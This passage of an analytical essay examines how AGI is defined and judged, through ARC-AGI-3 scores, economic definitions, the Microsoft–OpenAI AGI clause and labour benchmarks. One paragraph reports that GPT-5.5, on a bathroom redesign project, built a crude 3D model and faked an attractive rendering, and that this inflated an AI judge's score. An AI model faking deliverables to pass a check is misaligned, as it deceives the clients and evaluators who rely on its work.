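In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, a newer OpenAI model, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness keeps any notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. Many people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models took the test under different conditions. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

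Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims, even more strikingly, that a harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. This is an agent software vendor's own result, so I would not treat it as comparable to the official ones.

| Test | Model | Score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 (2020) | 0% | | Willison |
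| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | | Willison |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (December 2024) | 75.7% | Within the spending limit | Willison |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (December 2024) | 87.5% | 172 times the computing | Willison |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 0.18% | Official harness | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 (2026) | 0.43% | Official harness | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 7.8% | Official harness | OpenAI |
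| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 30.16% | Official harness | Strands Agents |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | Standard harness | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 99.9% | Provider Adapter | ARC Prize |

Astra's lower score is better for comparing models, but the higher one seems fairer for comparing it with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

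Astra was not efficient in every sense. Its best run cost $18,817. At the rate ARC Prize paid its human testers, before bonuses, that would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts at a game. Chollet's formula does not include money or energy, although he suggested in 2019 that other versions might.

### Does the distinction survive?

The distinction between usefulness and general intelligence still holds. Perfect scores would not make a lookup table more intelligent, and nothing Astra does makes AlphaFold more general. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* therefore still rejects automating most economically valuable work as a measure of intelligence, while granting that it is a useful goal.

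But Chollet also argued in 2024 that existing language models were becoming more useful because of bought skill, not because of any growth in intelligence. This is now hard to maintain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the 99.9% score alongside the model's abilities in software engineering and professional work. The settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score were the ones OpenAI already used in its commercial products. A company trying to make useful tools has produced a system that also learns unfamiliar games in fewer steps than most people.

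Both sides of the 2024 interview were partly right. Patel reported the view that developers could fairly easily give large models the ability to adapt. Chollet answered that this ability was the important part, not a technical detail. The sudden improvement in o3 suggests he was right that the models needed it, but developers added it much sooner than he expected.

One could object that OpenAI has simply trained Astra in a new kind of skill. In 2024 Chollet warned that developers could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them until few of the test puzzles were really new. They could do the same with small games. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, regrets that outsiders know so little about how Astra works. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he still considers it a genuine advance and is impressed that it builds symbolic models of the games, but says the key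 question is how robust this ability is.

Chollet's 2019 paper helps assess the objection by separating knowledge about a subject, which a fair test should control for, from built-in strategies for learning, which Chollet says *are* intelligence. Training may have given Astra skill, by teaching it what games of this kind tend to be like, or intelligence, by teaching it how to explore and form theories in unfamiliar settings generally. There would be nothing wrong with training it for intelligence. We can't tell from the score which explanation is right, because both predict success at ARC-AGI-3. They make different predictions about what Astra would do in a setting unlike a small game, where the rules are unclear and the goal might change.

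ARC Prize's verdict, which Chollet reviewed before publication, is that Astra represents "meaningful progress towards generalization", but the foundation does not claim it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that people may look back on about this time, and perhaps this model, as the moment AGI was created.

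When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not changed its standard by looking beyond that test. It judges AGI by learning efficiency, as Chollet does, and designs each test to find a remaining gap between AI and people, so passing one test closes one gap. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

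## Why do some people define or judge AGI by its economic impact?

Many of the people who build and fund AI have found an economic definition of AGI more useful than any test of learning, though ARC Prize rejects it. Their proposed thresholds range from earning a million dollars online to making the world economy grow by 10% a year. Some proposals measure what AI could do, while others measure the changes it has already caused.

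### From jobs to growth rates

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". As Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes him, AI programs pass if they can perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and he measures progress by the fraction of these jobs they can do. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include both office and manual work, such as receptionist, computer programmer, financial examiner and roofer's helper.

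*What is AGI?* (2013), an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that Nilsson changed the test partway through his paper. He began with programs that do people's jobs, then settled for the capability to automate those jobs, whether or not anyone did so, partly because many jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI suggested listing the economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and counting how many a machine passes.

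Karnofsky (2016) set out a broader idea in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written when the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy was about to make risks from AI a priority. Transformative AI, in his rough definition, is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed definition, which a technology can meet in any of three ways:

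- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI could itself become the main driver of such a transition.

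This is a very high bar, and Open Philanthropy later distinguished it from looser talk of "transformative technologies". But a system can meet it without having a broad range of abilities. Karnofsky wanted to include systems that excel in a few important sciences but lack most human abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that terms such as AGI, by contrast, imply that human-like or general systems deserve most of our concern.

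OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes this to mean that employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. He wrote in 2026 that AI clearly fell short of this standard. His reading is stricter than the charter's wording, since "most" could mean just over half.

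Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a smaller test in 2023. An AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, planning an online business, finding a manufacturer and listing the item for sale (Fortune, 2023). According to Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, he wanted to detect "artificial capable intelligence", meaning programs that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with little human help. He did not offer it as a test of AGI, which he considered a distant distraction.

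Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested an "economic Turing test" in 2025. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) explains that an AI agent passes the test for a job if it does the work and the employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that transformative AI has arrived when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, so that one job that pays $200,000 a year counts as much as four that pay $50,000. He borrows the term "transformative AI" from Karnofsky, but his condition is easier to meet than a new industrial revolution, because agents could pass these tests before society had changed much.

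Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told Patel in February 2025 that it was meaningless for companies to declare that they had reached AGI, and that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about seven years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

### AGI as a contract term

For several years an economic definition of AGI also had legal force. Under an agreement that began with Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, remarks that such an agreement needs something more concrete than the charter's definition. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI when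 its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

The figure came from a limit on investors' returns, not from any theory of intelligence. In effect, Microsoft would lose the technology only when OpenAI could afford to pay its early investors in full. Fletcher and Khan ask what it would mean for an AI to "generate" profit. They argue that if ordinary product sales count, reaching the threshold is only a matter of time. They also suspect that such a threshold rewards delay and vagueness. The reported wording would also have been hard to apply, because it required only the *ability* to make the profit, which somebody would have had to judge from a forecast.

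In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raised the question of how the panel would decide. That question stopped mattering in April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would share revenue with it through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft also kept its licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, though the licence was no longer exclusive.

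The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying that the company gave up exclusivity in return for certainty and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the AGI clause. The newspaper defines AGI in the charter's words and does not mention the profit threshold, so it is unclear which definition applied at the end. Either way, the companies replaced their AGI test with dates and a payment cap rather than a better test.

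This history supports Aguilera Briones's warning that whoever defines AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived. When a company profits from its own definition, outsiders have good reason to want someone independent to apply it, although the profit doesn't make the definition false.

### Why use paid work?

One reason to test AI on paid work is that jobs vary so much. Engineers can find a shortcut for a single impressive task, as they did with chess. In MIRI's article, the author writes that in the 1960s he might have taken a capable self-driving car as a sign of AGI, but Google built its car using detailed maps of almost every road it would drive on. A shortcut that works for driving is unlikely to work for a receptionist's job, and even less likely to work for a roofer's.

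Paid work is also harder to game than a benchmark. *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on a benchmark of work tasks, although AI's economic effects remained muted. Epoch AI attributes this gap partly to the need to run such tests quickly and automatically, which leads designers to choose clean tasks with definite endings. Employers can't limit the work they need done to tasks of that kind.

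Buyers also have a reason to judge AI carefully, because they can lose money when it fails. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* says that unqualified judges were the main reason some programs, as early as the 1960s, supposedly passed the Turing test. An employer who misjudges an AI bookkeeper may lose a lot of money, while a judge who is wrong about a chatbot loses nothing. Employers can still make mistakes, though, and Suleyman's test is especially open to luck, because someone could start a hundred online shops and report only the one that made a million dollars.

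The most important reason is that people's livelihoods depend on what AI does, whatever kind of mind it has. amistrongeryet, in *Beyond the Turing Test*, writes that the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job", rather than whether it can think. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, explains that workers have bargaining power because much of what they know is in their heads and can't be taken from them. Employers need that knowledge, so they have to give workers some share of the income and some voice in decisions. Once the knowledge is in a machine, someone can own it, transfer it and combine it with other knowledge. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but people who were no longer needed would be in a weak position if the owners later decided to stop sharing.

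None of this requires the machine to be conscious, or even to learn efficiently. Karnofsky set aside debates about machine consciousness because, as a funder, he wanted to know how many people AI would affect and how deeply.

### Is value the wrong thing to measure?

Critics object that economic value isn't a cognitive property. If translators' wages halve, a translation program does a smaller share of economically valuable work, even though the program hasn't changed. It would be odd to say the program had become less intelligent.

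Defenders can reply that the employment test uses pay only to select the tasks. Payment shows that somebody wanted a task done, and the test then measures whether a machine can do it. Nilsson's argument also makes the test better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. Brynjolfsson quotes Nilsson's claim that real human-level AI "would necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. If Nilsson is right, a system that can't do most of those tasks isn't at human level, but one that can might still lack human-level general intelligence, because it may do the work in some other way.

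OpenAI's charter avoids the objection differently, by making economic performance part of the meaning of AGI instead of evidence of something else. This definition is coherent, but people who hear that OpenAI has built AGI may think the claim is about the nature of the machine's mind.

Another objection is that economic tests mix capability with deployment. If a government banned hospitals from using an excellent diagnostic program, the program would add nothing to growth. Customers might also refuse to buy some kinds of work from machines, however good the machines are. Todd excludes such tasks, including certain kinds of art, when he imagines AI doing most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled person would cost. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do?* treats the limits on what machines take over as an open question even in a world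 with AGI.

Nilsson's revised test answers this objection by requiring only that machines *could* do the jobs. But if nobody has to hire the machine, testers must rely on something like MIRI's vocational exams, which developers can prepare for and which may omit the messy parts of a job. Mann's test is a reasonable compromise because real employers judge real work and the result doesn't depend on how fast the whole economy adopts AI. Nadella's benchmark depends entirely on the speed of adoption, so we can't tell from slow growth alone whether capability or adoption is lacking, although Patel does infer missing capability from low revenue.

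### The tractor problem

Farm machinery took over most of the work in agrarian economies, yet nobody considers a tractor a general intelligence. This is a problem for any test of AGI based on a share of work, because the result depends on when one measures the share.

Suppose that 70 of a country's 100 workers are farmers, and machines take over the work of 63 of them. Measured by the original mix of jobs, machines can now do 63% of the country's work, which is "most" of it. But the 63 farmers become builders, nurses and clerks, and the machines can't do those jobs. Food has also become cheap, so the machines' work makes up only a small part of the value the country now produces.

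The usual solution is to measure after the economy has adjusted. AI would then have to do most of the valuable work in the new economy, including the jobs that displaced workers had moved into. No tractor could meet this condition, and the condition also restores much of what people mean by "general", because the AI has to keep up as the tasks change.

Measuring economic impact later creates a different problem, because successful automation lowers prices. If AI did all office work for almost nothing, people might spend most of their money on services that still needed human workers. AI's share of spending could then be small even though it did an enormous amount of work. Farm machinery makes up little of today's economy, and someone in 1800 who learned this might wrongly conclude that it would never matter.

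The right baseline therefore depends on what one wants to know. A fixed baseline is better for judging the size of a change. Karnofsky's use of 2016 wages suits his purpose, because he wanted to know whether AI would transform society, and the mechanisation of farming was part of an earlier transformation. But a fixed baseline is a poor test of generality, because fifty years of ordinary software might do half the work of 2016 without anything like AGI. To judge generality, it is better to count how many of people's current tasks AI could take over at a competitive cost than to measure how much money AI earns.

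Small differences in how a milestone is worded can also shift forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which the median expert expected unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the full automation of labour an even chance only by 2116.

### Automating work or automating invention

Even a perfect measure of present work might miss what matters most for growth. Brynjolfsson imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to chanting for the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours because they would still have had only the goods and services of their time. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, not from cheaper versions of old ones.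 Brynjolfsson reports that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

The thought experiment depends on whether Daedalus's machines also automated invention. Daedalus was an inventor, and inventing was presumably some Greeks' work. If the machines had automated that work too, they would have led to more than pots and carts.

Some people care more about automated research than about automated work in general because it might speed up growth itself. If AI doubled output once by taking over existing tasks, the gain would equal about 35 years of growth at 2%, after which growth might return to its old rate. With research, new ideas raise output, and some of that output pays for more research. This loop is slow now because it takes decades to raise and train more researchers. If AI could do the research, money could buy more computers to run it on, which might make the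 loop much faster. Karnofsky calls AI that could do this PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. He said it could be a collection of systems and could be narrower than AGI.

Todd thinks AI that can automate AI research could arrive before AI that can do most other jobs, and he gives it about a 25% chance of arriving before 2029. Tests based on wages would barely register it at first, because researchers earn a small part of the world's wages. A system could also pass such a test by doing routine work without discovering anything.

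The best reply is to count research separately, as Karnofsky's detailed definition does. Nadella's benchmark also avoids the problem because it includes growth from any source, though only after the growth has happened. Brynjolfsson draws a different lesson from the Greeks, which is that developers should build tools that help people do new things, including invent. He thinks technologists, managers and governments already have too much incentive to favor AI that imitates human workers. If he is right, "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" may be a fair test of AGI but a bad target for developers.

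### Benefits without a price

Revenue and profit also leave out benefits that nobody pays for, such as the laboratory work that AlphaFold's free predictions save biologists. And a company with few competitors can raise its profits without making its product more useful. Some of the effects that worry Karnofsky would hardly appear in revenue. For instance, a government could use AI to watch its whole population without selling anything.

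This objection is serious for the $100 billion threshold but weaker for growth figures, which would eventually include some of the medicines that free predictions helped to create. It has little bearing on the employment test, which depends on whether a machine can do a job, not on what anyone charges for it. Economists can also estimate the value of a free service by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up.

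MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, and it wouldn't have general intelligence. Chollet argues something similar about any collection of skills. With enough narrow programs added, though, such a collection could in principle pass every economic test described here.

| Test | What it counts | Adoption or feasibility? | Could a collection of narrow tools pass? |
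|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test (2005) | Share of human jobs that AI can do | Feasibility, in the revised version | Yes, with a suitable tool for every job |
| Karnofsky's rough definition (2016) | A change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Adoption | Yes, and a few powerful tools might be enough |
| Karnofsky's wage condition (2016) | Tasks behind most jobs or over half of world wages in 2016 | Feasibility, at about human cost | Yes, with enough tools |
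| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Feasibility | Yes, if the tools together are "highly autonomous" |
| Suleyman's test (2023) | Turning $100,000 into $1 million | Real sales, but only by one business | Yes, if they can run the business together |
| Reported profit threshold (2023 agreement) | Ability to generate about $100 billion in total profits | Feasibility | Yes, even one very profitable tool might be enough |
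| Nadella's benchmark (2025) | World growth of 10% | Adoption | Yes, if they raise growth enough |
| Mann's economic Turing test (2025) | Half of all jobs, weighted by money | Hiring after a trial, not wide adoption | Yes, if different agents can pass for different jobs |

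## Does modest economic impact show that AI is far from general?

Economic tests of AGI set a standard for future systems, but people also use economic figures to judge existing ones. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that companies spend very little on AI compared with what they pay office workers because the models lack abilities that office work requires. The usual alternative explanation, which Patel calls "cope", is that new technology takes a long time to spread.

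### Why human-level AI should sell quickly

His argument runs as follows:

1. An AI with the abilities of a human knowledge worker would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb the skills of the company's other AI workers.
2. It would also be a safer choice. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but another copy of a proven model carries no such risk.
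3. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so they would take on such an AI at least as readily.
4. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would be willing to spend trillions on AI.
5. They spend far less.
6. So the models are nowhere near as capable as knowledge workers.

Borrowing a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, Patel argues that skilled, experienced immigrants find a place in an economy straight away, without waiting for companies to reorganise around them, and that an AGI could do whatever they do.

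Patel thinks the models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this answer misses why people are worth paying. A person can learn how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then learn the laboratory's next small task, from a short explanation, while nobody would build a training system for each. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence, except that Patel uses it to explain wages.

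Patel also notes that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if the models were about to learn such skills by themselves. One could reply that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every customer's copy learn it. Patel accepts this for browsers, but he says that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

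### Wages as a yardstick

Patel puts the gap between wages and AI revenue at four orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 10,000. This seems too high. Suppose knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, an illustrative figure within his "10s of trillions". At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $29 billion, so wages were about 1,000 times revenue. A factor of 10,000 would require wages of $290 trillion, but Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the output of the whole world economy as $118 trillion. A factor of 1,000 is still large enough for Patel's argument.

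The gap has since narrowed to about 220 times, based on press reports from the summer and autumn of 2026 that put the two companies' combined run rate at about $135 billion. These reports relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic has since published accounts to prepare for selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives that figure for the first half of the year, and *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026) gives $33.2 billion for the nine months to September. The difference is $16.9 billion for the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year, which is close to the $65 billion that Reuters had reported for the end of July. The OpenAI figure of about $70 billion remains unconfirmed.

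Anthropic's revenue rose nearly 150%, from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second, then grew about 46% in the third, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes the slowdown but expects growth to pick up again.

Wages are a flawed yardstick for AI revenue because automation lowers prices. If AI did all $30 trillion of knowledge work at 5% of the cost, its makers would earn $1.5 trillion. Revenue of $135 billion would then be 9% of what full automation would bring in, instead of less than 0.5%. Patel himself expects fierce competition between AI companies, which would tend to keep prices low. But some of the revenue doesn't come from doing people's jobs. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms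 of service, and Mint thinks these probably include rival companies training their own models on Claude's answers. Low prices could mean that AI does a much larger share of knowledge work than its revenue suggests, but they could hardly explain the whole revenue shortfall.

### Is it fair to move the goalposts?

People who expect AGI soon often complain that sceptics raise the standard whenever AI meets it. Patel thinks the complaint is often fair, but that raising the standard is sometimes justified. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Developers had solved the problems he thought stood in the way, including reasoning and learning from a few examples. Yet no model could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which is roughly what he means by AGI. He concluded that work requires more than he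 had realised.

This is a reasonable way to learn from a failed prediction. If passing a test turns out not to bring the abilities people expected, they should stop treating the test as sufficient. But the defence becomes circular if AGI means whatever would earn trillions of dollars, because low revenue would then rule out AGI by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about what the models can do. Patel's 95% standard avoids this problem as long as he sticks to it.

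Patel expects to tighten his criteria for AGI again. He predicts that by 2030 the models will generate hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue and be much better at learning on the job, but will still not have automated all knowledge work. Revenue may reach that level well before 2030.

### Why useful technology can spread slowly

Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had offered a different explanation a few months before Patel's essay. His *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, published in One Useful Thing, describes research by Ruthanne Huising on teams that mapped how their own companies worked. The teams found duplicated work, half-official ways of getting things done and processes whose output nobody used. Conventional automation needs clear rules, which such companies lack. So most of the 43% of American workers who had used AI at work did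 so informally, to solve their own problems.

Byrnes's example of immigrants is a good reply to this. A new employee joins the same disorganised company and learns how it works by asking colleagues. If an AI can't do this, the disorder is an obstacle partly because the AI lacks an ability that people have. Mollick also thinks AI might get around the disorder. Developers can reward a model for a good sales report without teaching it the steps, and the model may find its own way to produce one. He leaves open whether this will work for whole organisations.

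But some obstacles would remain even for a very capable AI. Patel's ideal worker could read all of a company's files in minutes, but only if the company gave it access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies, and that the law may forbid it in fields such as healthcare.

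Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to adopt them and spreading them through society. They expect the process to take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factories gained much from it only after owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. Electricity was useful throughout, so its small early effect on productivity was a poor guide to what it could do.

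Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples fit Patel's explanation better. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. Hospitals that hesitated to adopt the tool would have been right, because it did not work. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system can do a task but not dependably enough for real use. An employer would probably say that an unreliable worker lacks a necessary ability, so the two sides partly agree about the facts.

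According to Brynjolfsson's idea of the productivity J-curve, productivity may also fall before it rises. Suppose a company with 100 employees takes five of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its processes around AI. It produces about 5% less for the same wages, and the statistics don't count the new processes as output. If the new processes later raise production by 20%, a graph of productivity will dip and then climb, like the letter J. Microsoft's *Redesign first, then AI just works* uses the J-curve to argue that organisations, not models, are holding AI back. Microsoft sells AI to these organisations, so it has an interest in this explanation.

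The J-curve explains weak productivity better than it explains weak AI revenue, because companies in the dip have already started paying for the technology. Fast-growing AI sales and flat profits among the buyers would fit the J-curve, but they would also fit a product that is not yet worth the effort.

### When slow tasks set the pace

Impact can also be modest because AI helps with only part of a process. A bottleneck task limits the output of the whole process because AI does not speed it up. How much it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks have to come in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. At 0.5, tasks can replace one another only poorly.

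With an elasticity of 0.5, and if workers divide their time between tasks as they did before, AI multiplies output by:

1 ÷ (s/A + 1 − s)

Here, s is the share of tasks that AI speeds up, and A is how many times faster they become. If AI makes half of the tasks ten times faster, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. Even if it made them infinitely fast, output would only double.

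| Share of tasks sped up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

If a model already speeds up half of the tasks tenfold, improving it further at those tasks can therefore raise output by at most another 10%. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 90% of tasks would nearly triple output. This may be why Patel finds that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as pessimists predict.

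Reorganising work helps too. If workers can move their time to where it is most valuable, the tenfold speed-up of half the tasks multiplies output by 2.31 instead of 1.82, and the limit rises from 2 to 4. To reach 2.31, they would have to spend about three quarters of their time on the tasks that AI doesn't speed up. Changing people's jobs in this way takes time, as it did in the electric factories.

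A bottleneck can result from missing capability, as when someone has to check every contract because the model makes mistakes, or from slow adoption, as when the law requires a human signature however good the model is.

### Tests that leave adoption out

One way to separate the two explanations is to give a model real work and judge the result. No manager has to approve the software for such a test, so slow diffusion can't explain a failure.

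Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, did this with 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost the client $600, according to Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

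The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.

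Part of this increase probably came from better working conditions. The first agents had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Fable 5 could also spend $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other two models. But better conditions alone did not much help Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, which scored only about 4% even with a longer time limit and more software.

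These numbers help explain why a client might still choose a person. If Fable 5 used its full $150 on every project and the client threw away the failures, each acceptable result would cost about $950, well above the $600 the average client paid. A client who knew which projects suited the model could pay much less, but would first have to learn which ones did and would still have to check the work.

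Checking AI work is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate human evaluators gave it. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and make realistic pictures of it from a 3D model. It built a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which requires software skills that the AI workers often lack.

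Results on ordinary office tasks are much better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment, and other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. The average task takes a person seven hours. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%.

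More recent results are harder to compare with human work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval. Claude Opus 4.8 led that ranking in June 2026 with 1,890 points, but the points only compare models with one another. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests long professional workflows with verifiable outcomes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads, passing 45.9% of the 122 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%, even though it scored nearly perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 games under its best conditions.

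The GDPval result is evidence for slow diffusion. If a model can match professionals on about three quarters of a broad sample of office tasks, companies have probably not yet given it all the work it could do. But Brand and Burnham warn that GDPval supplies all the relevant information at the start, so the model never has to ask what a client wants or search through years of files. They expect high scores to mean that workers delegate and check more, not that employers can replace them. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark that mixes the relevant documents with irrelevant ones, the best score at the time was only 30%, on tasks that took experts two hours on average. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but Patel's explanation predicts that models will have difficulty with unfamiliar and messy surroundings.

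### What happens when people can use AI freely

Freelance markets are a good place to look for AI's effects because a client can switch from a freelancer to AI without reorganising a company. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. If the models had been able to do most of this work and only corporate habits had limited their use, demand should have fallen much further. The result therefore favours the explanation that the models lacked the necessary capabilities, at least up to March 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4%.

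Siddiq and Zhang also found that a freelancer's education, job history and ratings had become worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate had become a better one. This could happen if AI helped weaker freelancers produce work closer to that of stronger ones, giving clients less reason to pay extra for experience. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in this finding, but it is consistent with clients still paying people to work with AI.

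Software development is another case, since programmers took up AI early. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on software they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. Since they had access to the tools, the result suggests that the tools of early 2025 were not good enough for this kind of work.

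METR's follow-up, described in February 2026, suggested that AI was instead saving developers time. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. Many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helped most. Better tools explain the change within about a year more easily than diffusion does, although the developers had also had more time to learn to use them.

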